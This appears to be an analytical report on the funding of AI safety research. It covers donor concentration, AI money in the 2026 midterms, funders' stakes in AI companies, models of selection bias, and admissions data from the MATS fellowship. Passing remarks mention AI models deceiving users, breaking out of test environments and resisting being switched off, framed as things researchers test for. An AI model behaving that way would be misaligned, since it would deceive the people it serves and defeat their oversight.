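Although these numbers are rough, the fall in Coefficient's share looks real. If Coefficient gave $1 billion, its share would stay at 72% only if all other funders together gave about $384 million, less than half of the $852 million that Manifund expects. Even if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient's share would fall to 62%.

Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' shares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equally large suppliers that would make a market just as concentrated. For AI safety philanthropy, that number is about 1.9 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, which is still very few. The change is more important for a researcher who falls out with Coefficient, because the money available elsewhere should rise from about $157 million to $852 million.

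A count of funding organisations can overstate the number of separate donors, because one person may fund several of them. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in 2026 as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and supplies $29.0 million of the $63.1 million in its main round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's money were his and Tuna's, the couple would account for about 56% of the 2026 total. But other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. If a fifth of its AI money also comes from others, the couple's share is about 45%.

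More donors won't necessarily bring more varied opinions. Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the most pessimistic people in the field. Money that bypasses Coefficient may go to groups more alarmed about AI than those Coefficient would choose.

The table also leaves out government funding. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, for instance, run a programme that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research in areas such as interpretability and control. Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding outside the companies is therefore somewhat lower than its share of philanthropic funding.

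### What AI companies pay for

American AI companies took in about $41 billion in 2025, and by some measures the market had passed $100 billion for 2026 by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). All the philanthropic giving in Manifund's table for 2026 is less than 2% of that $100 billion. But companies spend most of their revenue on things that don't affect expert opinion, so the ratio exaggerates the industry's influence over what experts think.

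Salaries are a better comparison, and companies can easily outbid philanthropists for any particular expert. Berger writes in his letter that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and that Coefficient will not match such pay. At $2 million each, the whole $1.85 billion would employ about 900 people for a year, with nothing left for computers or offices.

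A researcher who turns down a company's offer and joins a grant-funded non-profit instead gives up a great deal of money, which weakens the idea that experts are pessimistic because pessimism pays. The pay gap does not weaken the charge that non-profits attract people who are already pessimistic, and may strengthen it, since the people most willing to take the pay cut are probably those who worry most. If the less worried go to the companies, the non-profits will become more pessimistic than the field as a whole. A government would have to consult both groups to correct for that.

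Companies also fund outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm joined other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on how AI systems behave in groups. Mercor, an AI company, offered $5 million to universities and other institutions in the US and UK. All of these contributions support safety work, and most are small compared with Coefficient's.

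A company that funds safety research benefits if the research makes its products safer or more trusted, but not if it concludes that nobody should build them. Corporate grants are therefore more likely to produce experts on managing AI than experts who favour stopping it. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is a philanthropy with similar priorities. It gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025, but Manifund describes its wider AI portfolio as more focused on beneficial uses and on accelerating AI capabilities.

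### Money in the 2026 midterms

The most visible contest over AI money took place in the US midterm elections, through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they act independently of the campaigns.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that its main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March, so these three households supplied about 99% of the money. By this measure, the industry's main political fund depends far more on a few donors than AI safety research does.

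Leading the Future announced much more money than its filings showed. In April, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported the group's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed, which tracks election money, found $80.8 million for the network's super PACs. Part of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the main committee received no new donations in the third quarter.

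Innovation Council Action promised in March to spend $100 million on the midterms, but dissolved its super PAC before the committee had raised or spent anything, according to *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). Two of the group's three directors are senior executives at the investment firm that David Sacks founded. Sacks is the Trump adviser who said distrust of AI was manufactured. The firm says it is not a donor. The group's director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist in late October, so the group may have more influence in Congress than it had in the election.

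On the other side, Public First supports stronger safeguards and has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Its non-profit arm said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That included $20 million from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic had therefore given at most about 40% of what the group had raised by the time of the second gift.

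Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. But if Anthropic pays for public education that the group would have carried out anyway, the group can spend more of its other money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

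*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November committees on the safety side had spent $44.4 million on the elections and those on the industry side $27.9 million. Other counts differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million across 68 seats, and Citation Needed gives $37.6 million for Leading the Future's network alone. By 1 December, Transformer had also recorded $2.5 million in late spending by the network's committee for promoting data centres, all of it in support of one Senate candidate. On Gage's figures, the safety side accounted for about 61% of the spending, so critics who call safety advocates the better-funded side are right about this election, at least as far as disclosed money goes.

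But much of the safety side's money did not come from the donors whom critics accuse of capture. Gage puts Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together in a separate camp of "AI populists", whose backers include teachers' unions and Democratic donors and who care mainly about who controls AI. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that individual researchers at OpenAI and Redwood also gave. Jacob Eliosoff, a donor who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told her he started giving because he had seen the early fundraising of the industry-backed Leading the Future and feared that it would silence candidates.

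Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It counts Anthropic among those companies, so the total should not be read as spending against safety rules.

The money didn't reliably win elections either. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million backing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in November, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same elections, so the losses may have had little to do with AI.

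Election spending and research grants bear on different parts of the dispute. Election spending can help decide whether Congress passes a ban on superintelligence or rewrites one later, but it does little to change what scientists would tell a government that asked whether superintelligence was safe. The $44.4 million and the industry's $27.9 million are therefore both weak evidence that either side has captured or bought off scientists.

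### The funders' stakes in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. Some of them may have sold shares since, but Moskovitz still had a stake worth billions as Anthropic prepared to go public. About 71% of the philanthropic money expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic, and from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI.

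A donor with $4 billion of Anthropic shares would lose $2 billion if a ban on superintelligence halved their value. Even a donor who planned to give every dollar to AI safety would lose the equivalent of two years of Coefficient's current AI giving. If the ban were already in force, the shares would rise when experts declared superintelligence safe, so the donor would have a reason to want the ban lifted early.

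Milder rules, however, can protect a leading company from its rivals. Sacks warned of "regulatory capture" when he opposed AI companies' calls for a government-coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic's support for Public First gives his warning some basis. An investor in Anthropic could profit if the public thinks AI is dangerous and Anthropic is careful, and so has a reason to encourage high estimates of risk while opposing the conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence.

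Tallinn's stated priorities go beyond what his financial interest would explain. According to Manifund, they include speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. Several of these would constrain Anthropic along with everyone else. People usually give more weight to a statement that would cost the speaker money. On that principle, Tallinn's support for restrictions deserves more credence than opposition from Andreessen or Brockman, whose political positions favor their investments. This is a reason to doubt that greed explains Tallinn's views, though he could still be sincerely mistaken.

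The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on the company whose products its grantees may study. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads its resilience programme, is also a co-founder of OpenAI. The programme covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. Most of this work helps society cope with advanced AI, on the assumption that companies will keep building it. A foundation with no stake in OpenAI might choose the same subjects, since they are important. But the OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to fund researchers who want to argue for a ban.

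Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff could soon become a major source of money for AI safety work. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made it easier for them to sell shares and act on their pledges to donate, although the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Before the flotation, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If these donors gave away 10% of that a year, or $37 billion, and 5% of those gifts went to AI safety, they would match everything that philanthropists expect to give the field in 2026.

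Donors whose money comes from Anthropic shares share Moskovitz and Tallinn's interest in avoiding a ban. Many also know and admire the company's leaders, which could make them slow to fund its critics. But many believe that AI could kill everyone, and will probably give to people who agree. Their money could leave people in the field at least as worried as they are now, but less willing to call for a halt.

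The Next Web sees another risk in tying money for independent scrutiny to AI companies' share prices, because a crash would cut the budget for examining AI just when the need for it grew. Whether the need would grow depends on the cause of the crash. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, there would be less risk to examine. But if they fell after a serious accident, philanthropists would have less to spend when governments most needed independent investigators.

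Coefficient has tried to remove part of the conflict. On 22 October 2026 it announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The donations are meant to leave Coefficient with no financial interest in companies affected by the policies it funds. According to the charity, the investments should total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

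The policy covers investments that Coefficient and Good Ventures make as part of their work. It would not by itself require Moskovitz to give up the shares he acquired by backing Anthropic early, which are probably the larger source of bias. Coefficient also has a slight interest in the donated shares. It already gives heavily to the Against Malaria Foundation, so if the shares did well, it could give the charity less cash and spend the difference elsewhere.

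## How funding can tilt a field without changing anyone's mind

A donor can shift a field's average opinion without telling any researcher what to conclude. If grants go more often to people with one view, and people with grants are more likely to stay in the field, that view becomes more common. Philosophers of science have studied this selection effect mainly in medicine, where the funder is usually a company with a drug to sell. The same mechanism could work for a charitable donor, but the medical evidence is a poor guide to how large the effect would be.

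### An invented field of 1,000 researchers

In a hypothetical example, a field starts with 1,000 young researchers, of whom 200 (20%) think the risk from AI is high. A funder gives grants to 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800. Of the researchers with grants, 80% stay in the field, compared with 10% of those without.

| | High-risk view | Other views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in the field | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
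| Receive a grant | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Stay, with a grant | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Stay, without a grant | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| All who stay | 62 | 108 | 170 |

Of the 170 people who stay, 62 (36%) hold the high-risk view, and nobody has changed their mind. Among the grant-holders who stay, the share is 60%.

The funder has not driven any sceptics out. Without its money, only 100 people would have stayed in the field, 80 of them with views different from the funder's. There are now 108 people with such views. The funder could truthfully point to dozens of people it supports who disagree with it.

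Funding tilts the field in this example only because the grants go disproportionately to worried researchers and affect who stays. If the funder had given its 100 grants in proportion, to 20 worried researchers and 80 others, 170 people would still have stayed, but only 34 of them (20%) would hold the high-risk view. The share would also have been 20% if grants had made no difference to who left.

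The funder doesn't have to prefer worried applicants either. Suppose 60% of the worried researchers apply for grants, only 10% of the others do, and the funder picks half the applicants at random. The grants again go to 60 worried researchers and 40 others. A fair review of applications therefore does not rule out a selection effect.

The tilt can also grow over time. If the next 1,000 recruits took their views from the people who had stayed, 36% of them would start out worried, and 57% of those who stayed would be worried. After a third round, the share among those who stayed would be 75%. If each new group instead formed its own views and 20% started out worried, the share among those who stayed would not rise above 36%.

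### Heart drugs and the researchers companies chose

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives the best-known account of selection by funders. Its main case is a class of drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Arrhythmias come before most heart attacks, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular. Their method took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

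Drug companies worked with Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there argued that measuring deaths cost too much. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. With generous funding, the researchers whom companies favoured published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the favoured researchers' method. Then in 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

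Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies. Winkle changed his mind after he noticed signs of deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts. They could fund someone else's work instead of arguing with him. Several industry-funded researchers later helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which is good evidence that they had been sincere.

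### Holman and Bruner's model

A sceptic could still suspect that the money had unconsciously influenced the heart researchers. Holman and Bruner simulated scientists whom funding cannot sway, to show that selection could mislead a field without that influence. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

1. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time with the drug, but the scientists don't know this.
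2. In each round, every scientist tests the option they think better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. The scientists' methods differ. The program gives each scientist a personal success rate for each option, which it picks at random from a bell curve around the true rate. One scientist's method may therefore make the drug appear to work 52% of the time.
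4. A company funds every scientist whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. Scientists start with 50 to 100 trials per round, and in different versions funding adds 20 or 100 more.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The replacement has random beliefs and copies the method of an existing scientist. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy them.

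The company's money adds results from methods that favor the company to the evidence everyone sees, and it brings more trainees to the scientists who use those methods. If a scientist who runs 75 trials gets funding for 100 more, newcomers become more than twice as likely to copy that scientist as to copy an unfunded colleague who runs 75.

Even modest funding made the scientists less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced that chance further. When all the scientists used the same method, the company couldn't select among them by method, so its money had no effect. Even without a company, differences in method made the scientists somewhat less likely to settle on the better option, because some happened to use methods that favoured the drug.

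In the simulation, scientists without funding change their beliefs even though nobody changes their method because of a grant. They reason correctly from the published results, but the company has added to the results on one side. In the invented field of 1,000, only the membership changes. A real field could change in both its membership and its beliefs, so funding could influence the beliefs of people who had never applied for a grant.

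Korf and O'Connor (2024), in *Networks and Values*, extend the argument from industry money to anything that makes some researchers more productive than others, including prestigious posts and journals' choices of what to publish. They argue that such advantages can affect how a whole community later judges evidence. They add that such models are aids to reasoning and do not directly predict what real communities will do.

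Holman and Bruner found that adding an independent funder can make the problem worse. They modeled a public agency that supports any scientist who runs more than 75 trials per round, regardless of who paid for the trials. A scientist who runs 60 trials doesn't qualify, but if the company funds 20 more, the scientist reaches 80 and gets public money as well. When the agency ignored trials that the company had funded, its grants helped the scientists find the better option.

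A government that funded AI safety researchers based on their publications and students could make the same mistake. Unless it discounted work that philanthropists had paid for, it would add to any tilt their funding had already caused. Holman and Bruner expect opposition to such a discount, and good researchers with philanthropic grants would have reason to call it unfair.

### Funders who have to learn whom to back

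In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start how much each scientist's method favours its drug. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) objected that no real funder could know this, and suspected that the assumption was producing the result. They built a model in which the company has to learn this from experience.

Their company chooses among 100 scientists over 400 rounds. It keeps a running score for each one, which goes up when a scientist it has funded reports a result it likes and down when it doesn't like the result. Half the time it chooses at random, so it keeps learning about scientists it might otherwise overlook. To the researchers' surprise, the company still disrupted the scientists' consensus. When the scientists' methods varied widely, it could even move the majority to the wrong answer.

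They also tested a funder that chose scientists at random. When it was the only funder, the scientists reached the right answer. When the company was funding scientists too, the random funder delayed the damage, and the scientists' methods had to vary more before the company could win.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Only funded scientists produce evidence in this model, so a company with no competitors controls all the evidence. The random funder chooses from all the scientists, whereas real grant lotteries can only choose from those who apply. A lottery does little good if mostly worried people enter it, as in the invented field. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto recommend more modelling before anyone commits to random funding.

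Their objection to Holman and Bruner is also weaker for AI risk than for medicine. A drug company can't know how a study will turn out, but a donor can often tell from an applicant's writing whether they think AI could kill everyone.

### Sharing only the convenient results

Funders and campaigners can also affect which results officials hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a tactic of the tobacco industry, which sent doctors and politicians genuine studies that happened to cast doubt on the harm from smoking.

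In their model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, and policy makers hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse. All the studies are real and nobody does bad science, yet policy makers can become nearly certain of the wrong answer while the scientists agree on the right one.

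The tactic relies on chance results. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, the old one works 50% of the time, and each study has ten patients. About 26% of studies will then show the new treatment working in fewer than half its patients. Twenty scientists would give the propagandist about five such misleading studies per round. With 100 patients per study, the proportion falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 to less than one in a thousand. Policy makers are easiest to mislead when the difference between treatments is small, the studies are small and they consult few scientists. Adding scientists can make things worse if policy makers still listen to the same number, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

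A campaign group could mislead officials without making a false statement by publicising every test in which an AI model deceived its user and none in which it behaved well. A company could do the same by publicising only the tests its model passed. Both omissions are equally misleading if officials want to know how often models deceive people. But if they want to know whether a model can break out of its test environment at all, one genuine case proves that it can, so omitting that case would mislead them, while omitting any number of uneventful tests would not.

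Selection and selective sharing can reinforce each other, because a funder who pays for more research of a congenial kind also increases the supply of convenient results to share. The research need not be poor. Weatherall and colleagues cite Wilhelm Hueper, a respected scientist who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported his work because another cause of lung cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor (2025) describe such work as accurate and often high in quality, yet misleading about causes. This kind of distraction is closer to the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms than to the charge that funding has produced a pessimistic expert class.

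### What sponsorship does to drug studies

The best measurements of sponsorship bias come from medicine. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

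In a Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second. The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

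Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most measures, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who checked each study for errors could therefore miss the bias. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the bias came from how researchers described their findings.

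Cochrane's comparison doesn't rule out that companies simply sponsor better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests this by comparing psychiatric trials that studied the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials its maker paid for, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the drugs, sponsorship by the manufacturer raised a drug's reported advantage by 49%, or 0.17 standard deviations.

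Oostrom found that companies did sponsor more effective drugs, but that this didn't account for the 49%. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials with disappointing results explain between half and 90% of the effect, depending on how many such trials there were. The effect was also smaller in trials that researchers had registered publicly before they began. Registration makes an unwelcome result harder to hide.

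### Selection, treatment or foresight

If AI safety grantees are more worried than other researchers, it could be because worried people were more likely to get grants, or because grants and training made people more worried. A third possibility is that donors backed people who were right before the evidence convinced everyone else.

These explanations can overlap. A donor who backed people because they were right also selected them, and the drug companies Oostrom studied both picked better drugs and produced biased evidence about them. But the explanations lead to different predictions.

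| What to check | Selection alone | Treatment effect | Donors backed people who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before the first grant | Grantees already more worried than the field | Grantees no more worried than the field | Grantees already more worried than the field |
| Estimates after the grant | Change no more than those of similar rejected applicants | Rise more than those of similar rejected applicants | Change no more than those of similar rejected applicants |
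| Grantees who become less worried | Tend to lose funding, whatever the evidence | No particular pattern | Lose funding only if events prove them wrong |
| Forecasts that events have settled | No more accurate than other people's | No more accurate than other people's | More accurate than other people's |

The evidence in the first two rows is consistent with both biased selection and good judgement. Telling them apart requires checking forecasts against events, or finding out what happened to grantees who followed Winkle's path and became doubtful. A donor who kept supporting those grantees would have a good answer to the charge.

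Grants change people's views only if grantees' views shift more than those of similar people who got no grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grantees' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 18% over two years, while that of rejected applicants rises from 10% to 15%. News that reached both groups probably explains five of the grantees' eight percentage points, and the other three could be due to the grant. In a survey of grantees alone, all eight would appear to come from the grant.

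A fair comparison needs a programme that does not choose people for their views. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies one, a two-week economics course for US federal judges that began in 1976. Business and conservative foundations paid for much of it. The course was popular with both Democratic and Republican appointees, and it admitted judges first-come, first-served, so the organisers could not pick sympathetic ones. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

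Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not yet attended or never did. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher sentences. Judges chose when to apply, so some selection bias may remain. But the result is good evidence that donor-funded training can change how experienced, independent professionals decide cases. It also counts against assuming that funding in AI safety works only through selection. Whether the judges' decisions became better or worse is a separate question.

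If the grantees had foresight, other researchers should come to agree with them as evidence accumulates. But in Holman and Bruner's model, unfunded scientists also come to adopt the funded view, mistakenly. Agreement from outsiders is therefore evidence of foresight only if something the donors had not paid for persuaded them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good example of such evidence, because the companies involved disclosed it themselves.

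### How well the comparison with medicine holds

A drug company profits if its drug looks effective, whether or not it is. Most AI safety donors have no product whose sales depend on whether AI looks dangerous. A donor who became convinced that AI was safe could spend the money on malaria nets instead, and so has good reason to want to know whether it is. Such a donor also has little motive to hide reassuring results, and hidden results explain most of the effect that Oostrom measured. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 is therefore a poor estimate of the bias in AI safety research, and the true figure could be smaller. Researchers may still leave tests that find no danger unpublished because nobody finds them interesting.

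The lack of a profit motive does less to rule out selection. Holman and Bruner's model would give the same results if a sincere donor replaced the company and thought the methods that favored its preferred conclusion were the best ones. Selection requires only that grants go to people with a particular view or method and help them stay in the field and train others. A donor who believes that AI may cause extinction will probably find arguments for that conclusion more convincing, and therefore more worth funding.

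Research on psychotherapy is a closer match for bias that comes from belief. Researchers often favour the therapy they developed or practise, and trials tend to favour it too. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes a review of 79 comparisons from 48 studies, in which this link was stronger where the studies' methods were weaker. That fits bias better than foresight, since researchers who had simply picked the better therapy should see it win in rigorous trials as well. Foresight may still explain part of the link, because people often come to prefer a therapy after good results. One remedy, according to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of a trial. AI researchers who are worried about risk and those who are sceptical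 could design tests together in a similar way.

Disputes about AI risk are also harder to settle than the one about the heart drugs. Researchers could show in a single trial that the drugs were harmful by counting deaths, but no such count is possible for extinction. A mistaken consensus could therefore last longer, whether it overstated or understated the risk. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a given model will deceive its user or resist being switched off, and sceptics can repeat those tests. Selection by funders should do the least damage to research on these claims, and the most to estimates that depend on judgement about systems that do not yet exist.

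The models also leave out a second funder with the opposite preference, which the AI industry may well be. Suppose the invented field also has a rival funder that backs 5% of the worried researchers and 30% of the others, and nobody takes money from both. Now 345 people stay, and 69 of them hold the high-risk view, which brings the share back to 20%. But 60% of the first funder's grantees are worried, compared with 4% of the rival's, so a government that consulted only one group would get a badly skewed picture of a field that was balanced overall.

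## Grants and training programmes for AI safety researchers

Grants shift a field towards one view only if people who hold that view get more of them and the grants help those people stay. In AI safety, both would happen mostly early in a career, when students decide whether to enter the field and funders decide whether to support them. One of the main training programmes has analysed its own admissions in detail, so the evidence on selection at this stage is unusually good.

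### From a student group to a fellowship

A common route into AI safety research begins at university, where a computer science student joins an AI safety group, reads a book such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and starts following online forums about how AI could go wrong. Students mostly join such groups on their own initiative, so they probably already found the subject worrying or interesting.

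The next step is often an online course, such as the introductory ones run by BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund. Of 342 people who took its alignment course in 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety roughly full time, and another 105 later began to. Of these newcomers, 85 had said beforehand that they wanted to work in the field, while the other 20 had shown no interest in such a career. The organisers think most of those 20 would have done something else without the course, though they had no comparison group. The course probably recruited some people to the field, but it seems mainly to have helped those who already wanted to join.

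After a course, a student can apply for a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving's first grant to MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent staff at the time. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 fellows, and admits 4–7% of applicants.

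The 12-week MATS research fellowship in summer 2026 offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. In a report on its early alumni, MATS thanked Open Philanthropy, donors connected with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and several smaller donors for their funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the donors behind MATS and ARENA, a course for engineers, as a tight circle aligned with effective altruism. Transformer is part of the same circle, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

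### What MATS selects for

MATS openly selects applicants for their motivation. It tells them that the fellowship is for people committed to AI alignment, security and governance, "not merely a general career in AI", and expects them to know the main accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) answered critics who thought such programmes were growing the field too fast and filling it with people who deferred to others' views. Kidd wrote that MATS designed its outreach and selection to attract applicants who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risk. MATS feared that other applicants might use the training to speed up AI capabilities, or take places from people who cared about existential risk.

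Applicants, like donors, can want to reduce a risk without thinking it likely. But people who think it more likely have more reason to apply, so selecting applicants for motivation probably favours them.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 804 reached the final stage. Mentors listed 189 of those as people they would take, and 126 received offers.

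Applicants also had to put a set of AI risks in order, and each got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the answer matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares the scores with mentors' choices:

| Applicants, by agreement with the reference order | Average score | Share listed by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
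| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Mentors were four times as likely to list applicants in the highest fifth as those in the lowest. The highest fifth made up 19% of applicants but about 34% of the people mentors listed. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI safety training programmes select applicants based on their beliefs.

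This does not yet show that MATS selects pessimists. The score measures whether applicants agree about which risks matter most, and two people who agree on that could put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 50%. Applicants who have studied the field longer may also both know the expected order and be better researchers. MATS attributes most of the pattern to the early stages of selection, but in its data much of the pattern seems to persist to the end. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor listed would have a higher score than one whom nobody listed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among finalists in the main research track, the figure was still 61%.

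The formula for choosing finalists in that track weights research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%, and does not score beliefs. An applicant whose research experience is distant from the mentors' topics keeps only 60% of the research score. Someone who scores 80 out of 100 in every category would get 80 overall with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. The relevance rule is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also favours people already in the field, who are probably more worried about AI risk than the average machine-learning researcher.

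Connections have a similar effect. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors listed 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Applicants with a referee from academic machine learning had a smaller advantage, at 11.3% against 7.1%. An equally able outsider would find it harder to get a reference from an AI safety organisation.

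Mentors continue to judge fellows' outlook after admission, when they rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". But in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the information in applications explains only 8% to 34% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Fellows who score high on one rating also tend to score high on the others, so a high mark for mission alignment may just mean that the mentor liked the fellow's research.

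### Where the fellows go

MATS says 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security. Of the 72 alumni who replied to an earlier survey in 2024, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to about 90%, if all of them did.

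In the previous section's hypothetical field, 80% of researchers with grants stay, compared with 10% of those without. MATS provides something close to the first number, but nobody has published the second. Its fellows had shown strong motivation before they arrived, and many would have found another way into the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. However, 78% of respondents said their publications possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, and one credited it with the existence of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

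The programme's influence also continues after it ends. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, they most often said it had helped them by improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a reference from a mentor (21). A reference from one programme helps win a place in the next, so a modest preference for insiders at each stage could compound into a large advantage over a career. If applicants with the favoured outlook were 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each of three stages, they would be about 3.4 times as likely to get through all three.

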